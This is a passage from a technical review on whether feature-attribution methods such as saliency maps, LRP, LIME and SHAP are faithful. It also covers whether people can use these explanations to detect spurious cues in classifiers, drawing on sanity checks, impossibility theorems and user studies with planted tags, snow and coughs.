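Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed changing the network instead of the input. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the pixels, and recomputed the heatmap at each stage. If the heatmap stays the same as the network loses everything it has learned, the heatmap can't be explaining what the network learned. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones, so their heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

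The heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero as it carries the gradient back through each ReLU, gave almost the same heatmap no matter how many layers were randomized. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM's result by that of guided backpropagation. The heatmaps from these two methods looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that doesn't use a classifier.

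With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird stayed visible after the researchers had randomised many layers, but the signs of the attributions were scrambled almost at once. With a black baseline, both methods give black pixels zero whatever the weights are, so a white digit on a black background keeps its shape. Heatmaps from these methods lose much of their information about the network if the software drops the signs. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the test and found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified is sensitive to the weights.

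*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) extended the criticism to LRP. With the αβ rule, the heatmaps of two standard networks depended very little on the later layers, even at the common setting of α = 2 and β = 1. With α = 1 and β = 0, LRP produced nearly identical heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same picture for one network.

The cause is repeated averaging. Suppose the last layer has a cat neuron and a dog neuron, and every layer below also has two neurons. In each layer, the first neuron passes 70% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 30% to the second, while the second neuron passes on 40% and 60%. This table shows how much of the relevance reaches the first neuron after a number of layers:

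| Layers passed | Starting from "cat" | Starting from "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 2 | 61% | 52% |
| 3 | 58.3% | 55.6% |
| 5 | 57.2% | 57.0% |

The difference shrinks to three-tenths of its size at every layer, so after five layers the category hardly matters. It shrinks because all the shares are positive. The basic LRP rule also has negative shares, which can preserve the difference. In ReLU networks without biases, that rule equals gradient times input. LIME and SHAP avoid the problem because they don't pass relevance through the layers.

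Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, give a single explanation for guided backpropagation and this form of LRP. They prove that in a random network with one sufficiently wide hidden layer, the resulting heatmap is approximately the input image. They conclude that such heatmaps show which input information the network uses in its decision, not how much each pixel contributes to it.

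This could produce false alarms in a search for irrelevant cues. If early layers respond strongly to lettering but later layers give it no weight for "horse", a heatmap that mostly follows the early layers could highlight a tag that the classifier does not use. The comparison on the PASCAL photographs used α = 2 and β = 1 for the deep network, so its heatmaps may have this weakness, although Sixt and colleagues did not test that network. The Fisher vector heatmaps came from the ε rule and a much shorter chain of steps. This weakness does not affect the experiments that removed the tag or changed the padding.

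Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, dispute the randomisation test itself. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a trained and an untrained network might both reasonably highlight it. In one of the tasks they designed to avoid this problem, each picture showed two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both objects for an untrained network and only the espresso for a trained one. The method's output can therefore depend on the network's training, though the evidence is a small number of example heatmaps.

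Binder and colleagues, several of whom developed LRP, make two further objections. First, the usual similarity score depends on how two heatmaps vary together. Two heatmaps of pure noise don't vary together, so a method that produces noise passes perfectly, and the gradients of deep networks are noisy. Second, randomising the upper layers leaves part of the network's behaviour in place. The upper layers can't respond to anything the lower layers have discarded, and strongly active features tend to stay influential. By their formula, if one group of features is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, the less active group has at most about a 3% chance of making the larger positive contribution to a randomised neuron.

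Binder and colleagues found that guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP clearly beat gradients and integrated gradients in removal tests on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Weight randomisation ranks the same methods in nearly the opposite order. Binder and colleagues accept weight randomisation as a yes-or-no check but reject it as a way to rank methods that pass.

Their objections to ranking are convincing, but they don't explain the cat and spaniel example, where the network was intact and only the category changed. A good removal score doesn't show that a heatmap is specific to its category, because covering the outlines of the main objects lowers the scores of many categories at once. Anyone using these rules can check this on their own classifier by computing a heatmap for a second category and seeing whether it differs from the first.

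### Features that cancel noise

An attribution can also describe the classifier's function correctly and still suggest a false conclusion about the data. Suppose a classifier looks for a disease using two brightness measurements from an X-ray. The brightness of a spot in the lung depends on the disease, s, and on the exposure, d. The brightness of an empty corner depends only on the exposure:

x₁ = s + d

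x₂ = d

Let s be 1 for patients and −1 for healthy people, and let the exposure have nothing to do with anyone's health. The classifier can recover s exactly by subtracting:

score = x₁ − x₂ = s

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses these equations as its simplest example. At an exposure of 3, a patient has measurements of 4 for the lung and 3 for the corner, and a score of 1. Gradient times input assigns 4 to the lung and −3 to the corner. A healthy person has measurements of 2 and 3, and the corner again gets −3. The corner looks like important evidence against the disease, although it contains no information about the disease.

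The corner is what statisticians call a suppressor variable, a feature that improves predictions by cancelling noise in another feature. Its weight can be even larger in magnitude than in this example. Under the general formula in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), a corner that registers only a tenth of the exposure would need a weight of −10.

Cancellation need not be perfect. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, consider a first feature equal to the label, 1 or −1, plus noise, and a second feature that is only noise. With standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation c between the two noises, the best linear classifier weights them in the ratio

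w₂ / w₁ = −c × s₁ / s₂

If the variances are 0.8 and 0.5 and the correlation is 0.8, the ratio is −1.01, so the uninformative feature has slightly more weight than the informative one. This weight is justified because accuracy rises from 87% with the informative feature alone to 97% with both. Haufe and colleagues give a medical example in which a disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. A classifier may still need age to determine whether a blood pressure is high for that person.

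A method has the statistical association property if it gives importance only to features that are statistically linked to the label. Gradients, integrated gradients, LRP, LIME and the usual forms of SHAP all lack this property. Removal tests don't expose the fault. Setting the corner to zero raises the healthy person's score from −1 to 2 and makes the classification wrong, so the corner appears important in the test.

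Editing the corner changes the score, so defenders of these methods can rightly reply that the corner is important to the classifier. It is a cue by this report's usage, but not a spurious correlation, because it is uncorrelated with the label. Changing the exposure when taking the X-ray would change both measurements but not the score. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) notes that explanation methods don't distinguish a suppressor from a confounder, which influences both the label and another feature.

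Checking whether the suspected cue alone predicts the label in the data can help distinguish a spurious correlation from a correction, which editing the input can't do. A spurious correlation is plausible if the cue does predict the label, as the hospital did for pneumonia. If not, the classifier may be using the cue as a correction.

The Pattern method builds this check into the explanation by relating each feature separately to the classifier's output. In the X-ray example, the output equals s, which is unrelated to the corner, so the corner gets zero. Haufe and colleagues report that newer versions for non-linear models have improved results on benchmarks. However, Pattern can make the opposite mistake and credit a feature the classifier doesn't use. If a classifier uses only the tag and most tagged pictures show horses, the horse's shape also correlates with the output, so Pattern credits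 it too, which could hide the classifier's reliance on the irrelevant tag.

In the April 2026 version of their paper, Haufe and colleagues argue that developers should state the question an explanation is meant to answer before designing a method for it. They want methods checked by proof where possible and against data with known answers. They present the association property as one criterion for these checks, necessary but not sufficient. A method could satisfy it and still highlight a feature that the classifier ignores.

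### Where the evidence is, but not what it is

Blur is as hard to show in a heatmap as the sepia tint that Ribeiro and colleagues mention, and a heatmap for blur may also look sensible. For example, suppose two classifiers are given a picture of four pixels in a row, with values 0, 0, 1 and 1. One measures sharpness by adding up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. The other subtracts the second pixel from the third, so it detects an edge only between those two pixels.

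Both give this picture a score of 1, and gradient times input puts all the relevance on the third pixel for both, so the heatmaps are identical after scaling. Moving the edge one pixel to the left, which makes the pixel values 0, 1, 1 and 1, leaves the sharpness score at 1 but reduces the other score to 0. Similarly, relevance along the outline of a lung in an X-ray could mean that a classifier uses the lung's shape or the sharpness of the whole picture.

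Concept relevance propagation gives a partial answer by showing which internal features carried the relevance. A tester still has to interpret those features, and can often learn more by varying one property, for example by blurring every picture equally and measuring how the scores change.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some attributions can be no better than guessing for questions about small changes to an input. They ask how the output behaves while one feature moves within a fixed distance of its current value. The theorem has three main conditions:

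- The method is complete (its attributions add up to the difference from the baseline) and linear. Linear means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each attribution depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both requirements.
- The baseline includes values outside the range in question.
- The classifier could be any member of a class that includes functions built from straight pieces. Ordinary neural networks with ReLU satisfy this.

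The result is

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a feature that the classifier responds to, and specificity is the chance of correctly ruling out a feature that it ignores. Both are worst-case values over all possible classifiers. Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for each, which reaches the limit.

An example with a single feature shows why. Suppose a watermark has a brightness of 0.8 and the baseline is 0. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the score at 0.8 minus the score at 0. One classifier's score rises from 0 to 1 at a brightness of 0.5, then stays flat. Another's rises from 0 to 1.3 at 0.5, then falls steadily to 1 at 0.8. The attribution is 1 for both, but dimming the watermark to 0.7 leaves the first score unchanged and raises the second by 0.1.

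Removing the watermark entirely lowers both scores by 1, as the attribution indicates. The theorem doesn't cover complete removal, because the range would then include the baseline. This matters for finding artefacts, because the natural test is to remove the whole tag. Attributions can still differ from the effect of removal when several features interact, for example when either of two tags is enough on its own.

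Worst cases might be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight data sets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method beat guessing by much on pictures. The picture tests changed one pixel at a time, by up to a tenth of its range. A copyright tag covers hundreds of pixels, so we can infer little from these results about whether a heatmap would highlight it.

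The theorem leaves three things standing. Attributions do recover the behaviour of linear models. Gradients correctly describe sufficiently small changes. And anyone can query the classifier directly. If its output can't change faster than L times the input, n random queries detect an effect of size ε within a distance δ with

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, an effect of 0.01 and a distance of 0.05, five queries give a sensitivity of 92%. The cost rises steeply with the number of features. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 queries for a sensitivity above 90%.

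*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a Lean-checked proof of a different limit. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models, and complete (ordering every pair without ties). Suppose two watermarks always appear together. One network may learn to use the first and another the second, so using the same ranking for both would misreport at least one of them, unless the ranking declares a tie. Someone auditing one finished classifier can give up stability, but the finding may not hold after retraining.

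### Explanations that vary or that someone has manipulated

LIME and Kernel SHAP can give different explanations when rerun on the same classifier and input, because they draw altered copies of the input at random. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that LIME's coefficients for text settle as the number of copies grows. But the number that guarantees this increases with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, and at the default neighbourhood width it includes a factor of about 10⁶⁹. LIME uses 5,000 copies by default. The coefficients may well settle with far fewer copies than the proof requires, but the proof does not guarantee this, so it is sensible to repeat the run and check whether a suspicious word keeps its rank and sign.

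Gradients and LRP involve no sampling, but they can depend on how the developers encode the input. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes a test by Kindermans and colleagues that changes the input and the model in ways that leave the predictions the same. Suppose the toy horse classifier now records a missing tag as 1 and a present tag as 2, and its bias falls from −1.0 to −3.0 to compensate. Every score stays the same, but gradient times input now gives a present tag 4.0 instead of 2.0, and a missing tag 2.0 instead of 0. Measuring from the value for a missing tag restores the original attributions, so developers can avoid this problem by stating the baseline.

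Deliberate manipulation is harder to guard against. Haufe and colleagues cite work showing that people can make explanation methods produce arbitrary results, and add that a provider could choose whichever method gives the most convenient answer. One way to manipulate gradients is to use features that always equal each other in real data. If the left and right borders of every photograph are equally bright, adding 5 × left − 5 × right to the horse score changes no prediction. But the borders now have gradients of 5 and −5, compared with 2.0 for the tag, so in a heatmap scaled to its largest value the tag fades to 40% of full colour.

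Methods that alter the input have a different weakness. A provider could build a classifier that uses the tag on ordinary photographs but switches to the horse's shape whenever it detects grey patches. Nearly all of LIME's altered copies contain grey patches, so LIME would report that the classifier uses the shape. Pasting the tag onto ordinary photographs of cars would still reveal that the classifier uses the tag, because those photographs have no grey patches.

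## Can people use explanations to find a cue they do not suspect?

Even a faithful heatmap is useful only if the person looking at it notices that something is wrong. Some researchers have tested this directly by showing people explanations of a flawed classifier. Others have planted a cue and checked whether explanations pointed to it. Early experiments with people were encouraging, but later ones were much less so.

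### Choosing and repairing a text classifier

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people could use LIME to choose between their two newsgroup classifiers. One relied on header words and names, and the other did better on web pages because the researchers had removed many of those words. They recruited people with a basic knowledge of religion but no expertise in machine learning through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person saw both classifiers' explanations side by side for six posts, with six words per explanation, and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world.

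The experiment had four versions, with 100 people in each. The explanations came either from LIME or from a simpler method that removes the most influential words until the prediction changes. The posts were chosen either at random or by SP-LIME. People were good at identifying the better classifier in all four versions and did best with LIME explanations of posts that SP-LIME chose.

Every participant saw explanations, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the explanations helped. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people looked at many mistakes on the same newsgroups without noticing serious problems in the data. But comparing two classifiers side by side is also easier than auditing one, because a list of header words looks odd next to a list of words about religion.

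In another experiment, people tried to repair the worse classifier. Ten participants each looked at ten explanations of ten words apiece and marked the words that the classifier should not use. The researchers retrained the classifier once for each participant, leaving out the words that participant had marked, and showed each new classifier to five more people. After a third round they had 250 classifiers. The participants spent an average of 3.6 minutes per round and did not know that the researchers would test the classifiers on web pages. Accuracy on those pages improved, and it improved more when SP-LIME chose the posts.

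The participants also largely agreed with each other. Of the 200 words they removed on average with SP-LIME's posts, 174 were chosen by at least half of the participants. Nobody had to suspect "Posting" in advance, because anyone who reads the word in an explanation can see that it has nothing to do with atheism. A highlighted patch of an X-ray is much harder for a non-expert to judge.

Ribeiro and colleagues also ran simulations that depended even more on users recognising bad evidence. They added ten artificial features that were twice as common in one class as the other in the training and validation data, but equally common in the test data. A simulated user then chose between two classifiers with nearly the same validation accuracy. LIME helped this user choose the better one, but the simulation assumed that the user would distrust every artificial feature in an explanation.

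### Wolves, huskies and snow

The best-known test used photographs of wolves and huskies. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier was a logistic regression on features from an early layer of a deep network. On 60 other pictures, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

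The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten pictures with the classifier's predictions. The classifier labeled eight correctly and misclassified a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same pictures with LIME explanations and answered again.

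| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, but the cue was not hard to find. All ten predictions, including both mistakes, fit the rule "snow means wolf", and 12 students had already thought of it. The study also had no comparison group, so some students might have named snow the second time just because they had looked at the pictures again and the researchers had repeated the question.

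Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a larger version with comparison groups. In each of three rounds, the 242 participants studied five pictures with the classifier's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new ones without explanations. The classifier was wrong on half of the pictures, so recognising the animals did not help participants predict its output. One comparison group saw no explanations, and another saw a map of visually striking areas that did not depend on the classifier.

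The researchers repeated the experiment with two families of leaves and with two species of fox from ImageNet. The table shows the percentage of the classifier's outputs that people predicted correctly in the last session. SmoothGrad, one of the methods, averages the gradients for many noisy copies of a picture.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
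| Map unrelated to the classifier | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Gradient | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |
| Gradient × input | 67.9 | 79.5 | 62.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2 | 85.3 | 58.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Occlusion | 78.1 | 82.9 | 55.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |

For huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad gave a statistically significant improvement over no explanation. This supports Ribeiro and colleagues' finding, since people could hardly have predicted the classifier's mistakes without learning something about the background. No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that the regions highlighted for the two species looked too similar. A heatmap that marks the snow is easy to interpret, but one that marks the ears does not show which property of the ears matters.

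Scores on removal tests did not predict which methods would help people. If anything, the methods with better scores were slightly less useful, so developers can't rely on faithfulness scores alone to choose a method for human auditors.

### Planted tags, stripes and blur

In these experiments, the cue was plainly visible in the pictures. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked what happens when the person doesn't know what to look for. They imagine an engineer who is given a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag.

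They used three data sets, in which the network sorts hand X-rays into five stages of growth, knee X-rays into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of dogs into ten breeds. In each data set, they planted a cue in the training pictures of a single category. The cue was a small text tag, a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag "MGH" appeared only on pictures of children before puberty.

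Planting a cue doesn't guarantee that a network will use it, so the researchers tested whether it did. They took cue-free pictures that the network assigned to other categories, added the cue, and measured the share that switched to the cue's category, which they call the spurious score. If adding the tag to 200 X-rays makes the network label 180 of them "pre-puberty", the score is 0.90. The researchers counted a network as reliant on a cue if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and category.

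They then compared heatmaps using a standard measure of how similar two images look. They treat values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high. The measure has three uses:

- **Known cue:** how closely the reliant network's heatmap for a picture with the cue matches an ideal heatmap that marks only the cue. A high value is good.
- **Unknown cue:** how closely the two networks' heatmaps match for a picture without the cue. A high value is bad, because the reliant network then looks normal.
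- **False alarm:** how closely the two networks' heatmaps match for a picture with the cue. A high value is bad, because the normal network then looks reliant.

These are the results for the hand X-rays:

| Method | Tag, known cue | Tag, unknown cue | Tag, false alarm | Blur, known cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
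| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 |

The methods located the tag reasonably well when it was in the picture, but they did not locate the blur well. Guided backpropagation marked the tag best, but its heatmaps for the reliant and normal networks also looked the most alike, which fits its failure in the weight-randomisation tests.

False alarms were a serious problem in the dog photographs. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the normal network's heatmaps with the ideal heatmap for a tag. With plain gradients, the similarity was 0.76 for the normal network and 0.71 for the network that relied on the tag. A highlighted tag in a plain-gradient heatmap is therefore no evidence that the network relies on it.

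The results for an unknown cue are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods could not conclusively reveal such a cue. But values of 0.35 to 0.39 are weak similarity by their own scale, so most methods produced different heatmaps for the two networks. This difference would help an engineer only if they had a normal network for comparison and knew how much the heatmaps of two normal networks usually differ. Even then, a heatmap can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture, so the engineer would have to infer the problem from changes elsewhere.

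The researchers also tested two other kinds of explanation. One, concept activation (TCAV), starts from example pictures of a concept the user chooses. It finds the direction in the network's internal activations that separates these pictures from others, then measures how sensitive a category's score is to changes in that direction. TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but it did not detect reliance on the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the results for reliant and normal networks were statistically indistinguishable.

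Influence functions instead rank the training pictures by their effect on a given prediction. When a network relied on a cue and the test picture contained it, more of the top-ranked training pictures contained it too. Someone would still have to choose a test picture with the cue and notice what the top-ranked training pictures had in common.

### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to assess networks that recognised dog breeds. The researchers warned only a randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues. The participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV results, influential training pictures or only the predictions. They rated how likely they were to recommend the network for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

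| What people saw | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Reliant network, no warning | Reliant network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The researchers conclude that only TCAV was effective, and only for people who had a warning. The median for people who had both the warning and the TCAV results was 2, the only median below the midpoint.

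The ratings also support a milder reading, in which the explanations made people somewhat more cautious but not enough to reject the network. Without a warning, the reliant network got a median rating of 3 with each kind of explanation and 4 with predictions alone, and Adebayo and colleagues mark all three lower medians as statistically significant. People who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV also rated the reliant network one point below the normal one. Someone deciding whether to use a medical classifier would need a clearer signal.

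Whether someone recommends a model is also an indirect measure of whether they have found a cue. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) reports that people in its pilot studies judged a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. A rating of 3 could therefore come from someone who missed the cue or from someone who saw it and didn't mind. In the husky experiment, three students still trusted the classifier after seeing the explanations, but only two failed to name the background, so at least one named it and trusted the classifier anyway.

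Sixt and colleagues therefore asked people which properties of a picture mattered to the network. The pictures showed two imaginary species of animal, made of blocks, that differ in the position of their legs. In the training data, colour and block shape were also linked to species. The researchers measured how much the network used each property by changing one at a time. Changing the legs flipped 41.7% of predictions, colour 7.1%, block shape 3.9%, and the background, which was not linked to species, 2.6%.

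Each of the 240 participants saw one of three displays. The first was a plain grid of 50 pictures, sorted by the network's score. The second showed how a picture would have to change to get a different score (a counterfactual explanation). The third grouped image regions into concepts that an algorithm had found. Participants did better with the grid than with the concepts. With counterfactuals, they did about as well as with the grid overall and better for some properties.

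The grid was not especially good, since 50 people in an earlier study had struggled to find both colour and shape with it. It is a useful comparison because it requires no explanation method. The study did not test heatmaps, and its pictures would not have been a fair test of them, because colour and shape occupy the same pixels. But the study also raises a problem for the husky experiment, because a grid of pictures sorted by the "wolf" score would have put the snowy ones on one side, and more of the students might have noticed the snow without LIME.

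### Can a program see what people miss?

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argued, in reply to Adebayo and colleagues, that explanations contain information about unknown cues even if people can't see it. They also criticised the similarity measures, which barely distinguished ideal explanations from noise in a test with made-up heatmaps. Ideal explanations scored 1.000 for a known cue and 0.991 for an unknown one, while pure noise scored 0.965 and 0.996.

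They replaced the human judge with a program. For each of three planted cues (a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole picture), they trained 100 networks that relied on the cue and 100 that did not. They generated explanations from 70 networks of each kind and trained a classifier to tell which kind of network each explanation came from. The Explainer Divergence Score is this classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 networks. A score of 0.5 means the explanations contain no usable information.

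With integrated gradients, the scores were between 0.72 and 0.83 on a set of simple shapes and between 0.99 and 1.00 on a set of shapes in three-dimensional scenes. In the second set, they stayed at 0.98 or above even for pictures that lacked the cue and came from categories unrelated to it. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those heatmaps that would have alerted a person.

This is good evidence that relying on a cue changes a network's explanations beyond the cue itself. But it doesn't show that anyone could find an unknown cue this way. The program was trained on 70 networks with a particular cue and then tested on others with the same cue, so it used information that the engineer lacks. It also classifies the network without identifying the cue. A more relevant test would be to train the program on networks that rely on tags or stripes, for instance, and see whether it could detect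 one that relies on blur. The pictures were also far simpler than X-rays.

### Planted cues in photographs and text

Other tests with planted cues involve no people and check only whether the explanation highlights the right part of the input. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) took photographs of two bird species and assigned the labels at random, so that the bird itself was useless for predicting them. They then altered every picture that had been given one particular label, by adding a watermark or noise, blurring a region, or changing its brightness or hue. The alteration was therefore the only cue the networks could use to predict the label.

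Of the 100 networks they trained, 70% had an accuracy above 95%, which was possible only by using the alteration. Nearly all of the attribution should therefore have been in the altered region. The researchers measured

share in region = Σ |attribution| inside the region / Σ |attribution| over the whole picture

A meaningless heatmap would assign attribution to a region in proportion to its area. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the picture. The other 31% fell where there was no useful information, and results depended strongly on the kind of alteration.

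The methods often detected a watermark's presence better than its absence. If a network labels a picture "tern" because there is no watermark, the evidence is an empty corner, which LIME can't switch off. SHAP also gave more weight to watermarks in larger type, although the networks depended on small ones just as much. This is a problem for auditors, who need the most help with the cues that are hardest to see. Similarly, *Feature salience* (2026) argues from studies with watermarks and lightness that explanations depend on how much a feature stands out, not on how informative it is for the task.

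In an experiment on text, Zhou and colleagues used beer reviews with random labels. They changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews with one label and to "a" in reviews with the other. The network's accuracy was above 97%, so it must have been using these articles. The articles made up 7.9% of the text and received 8.6% of the network's attention weights, which some researchers had treated as explanations. Someone reading those weights would have had almost no chance of finding the rule.

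Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested more methods on two kinds of text classifier, an LSTM and BERT (an early pretrained transformer). They inserted artificial words into some of the texts and made the label depend on them. In the simplest version, one word determined the label. In the others, a word counted only if another was present, or the label depended on the order of two words. Real cues can also depend on combinations of words. Some film-review classifiers rely mostly on a rating such as "3 out of 10" when the review contains one, and the "3" means little without "out of 10".

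The table shows results for long film reviews. Each figure is the share of top-ranked words that belonged to the planted cue, counting only the top word for the simple cue and the top two for the others.

| Method | BERT, one word | BERT, word in context | BERT, word order | LSTM, one word | LSTM, word in context | LSTM, word order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of gradient | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
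| Gradient × input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder as baseline | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

No method was best in every case. The size of the gradient worked very well for BERT but found only about half of the two-word cues for the LSTM. Gradient × input was perfect for single-word cues in the LSTM but poor when the cue was a word in a particular context. Small choices also mattered. The gradient for a word is a long list of numbers, and averaging them instead of measuring the list's overall size reduced BERT's score for single-word cues from 0.99 to about 0.4.

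Both teams' results support Zhou and colleagues' advice that developers should plant a known cue in a similar classifier, and check that their chosen method highlights it, before explaining the real one. This tests the method, the settings and the type of model together, but only for the kind of cue the developers thought to plant. Bastings and colleagues' results show that success with a single word does not carry over to a pair of words.

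### Coughs in happy speech

In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) planted a cue in recordings of people expressing four emotions by adding a cough at a random point in every "happy" clip. The classifier's AUC for "happy" rose from 0.761 to 0.943, so an ordinary test would have made the flawed classifier look much better than the original.

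They explained its predictions with a variant of LIME that silences pieces a tenth of a second long and fits a random forest (a model made of many decision trees) instead of a linear model. These explanations ranked pieces containing coughing above the others, with an average AUC of 0.92.

Bolaños and colleagues write that in a real case such explanations would reveal the problem to a developer who did not know about it. That is likely for coughs, since they were in every "happy" clip and a listener would recognise one immediately, but the researchers did not test listeners. The original classifier's explanation for one clip also gave some weight to the added cough, though more to the word "great". That classifier's training data probably contained few coughs, so the cough may have affected its score only because the sound was unfamiliar. A developer who saw only that explanation might wrongly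 suspect that the classifier had learned to use coughs as a cue.

The background traces in clinical speech recordings would be much harder to find this way because they are present throughout a clip. No piece would stand out, and a person who listened to the highlighted part might hear nothing unusual.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Some recent user studies measure something other than whether people can find an unsuspected cue. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate gradient heatmaps from three networks. They rated whether each heatmap gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. These ratings can't show whether an explanation exposes a bad cue, because a heatmap that exposes one should lower trust, and a method that hides it could score higher.

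*DEXTER* (2025) explains vision models with generated pictures and text. In its study, 100 crowd workers judged how well the pictures matched the classifier's attention. One classifier had learned the category "dog sled", but none of its five most important features included a sled. Anyone who saw a list of those features could notice the missing sled, which may be easier than noticing a pattern across many heatmaps.

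Specialists do not necessarily benefit from heatmaps either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of studies with clinicians, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI system's predictions and 88.5% when they also saw SmoothGrad heatmaps. The last increase was not statistically significant. The test shows that heatmaps added little to diagnosis, the surgeons' everyday task, but it did not measure whether heatmaps help people discover a hidden cue.

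### Why the results differ

Finding an unsuspected cue takes several steps, and the experiments test different ones. The person has to look at an input that contains the cue, the explanation has to highlight it, and the person has to realise that it is a problem. The chance of success is the product of the three:

P(found) = P(cue is in the inputs) × P(highlighted, if present) × P(recognised, if highlighted)

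Suppose someone inspects ten pictures of horses, and there is an 89% chance that at least one has a copyright tag. If the heatmap highlights a tag 70% of the time and the person then recognises the problem half the time, the chance of finding the problem is 0.89 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 31%. A method that does well at one step can therefore still fail overall. The planted-cue tests on text and audio measured highlighting only on inputs that contained the cue. Ribeiro and colleagues' simulation assumed perfect recognition, and Adebayo and colleagues' measure for unknown cues used only pictures without the cue.

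The successful experiments made every step easy. Snow is visible and occupies a specific part of a picture. It was in half of the pictures the students saw, and almost half of the students already suspected it. People did not suspect the header words, but these appeared in the explanations and obviously had nothing to do with religion. Highlighting does not reveal a blurred background as the cue, even to someone who knows about the blur.

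Suspecting a cue helps at every step. Someone who suspects a hospital tag can choose X-rays that have one, generate explanations for the category that the tag might favour, and test the tag as a concept with TCAV. Adebayo and colleagues recommend this approach. People who suspect no particular cue tend to rely on their expectations. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (2021) warns that people find a model's output easier to predict when the model behaves as they expect, which can make an explanation seem more helpful than it is.

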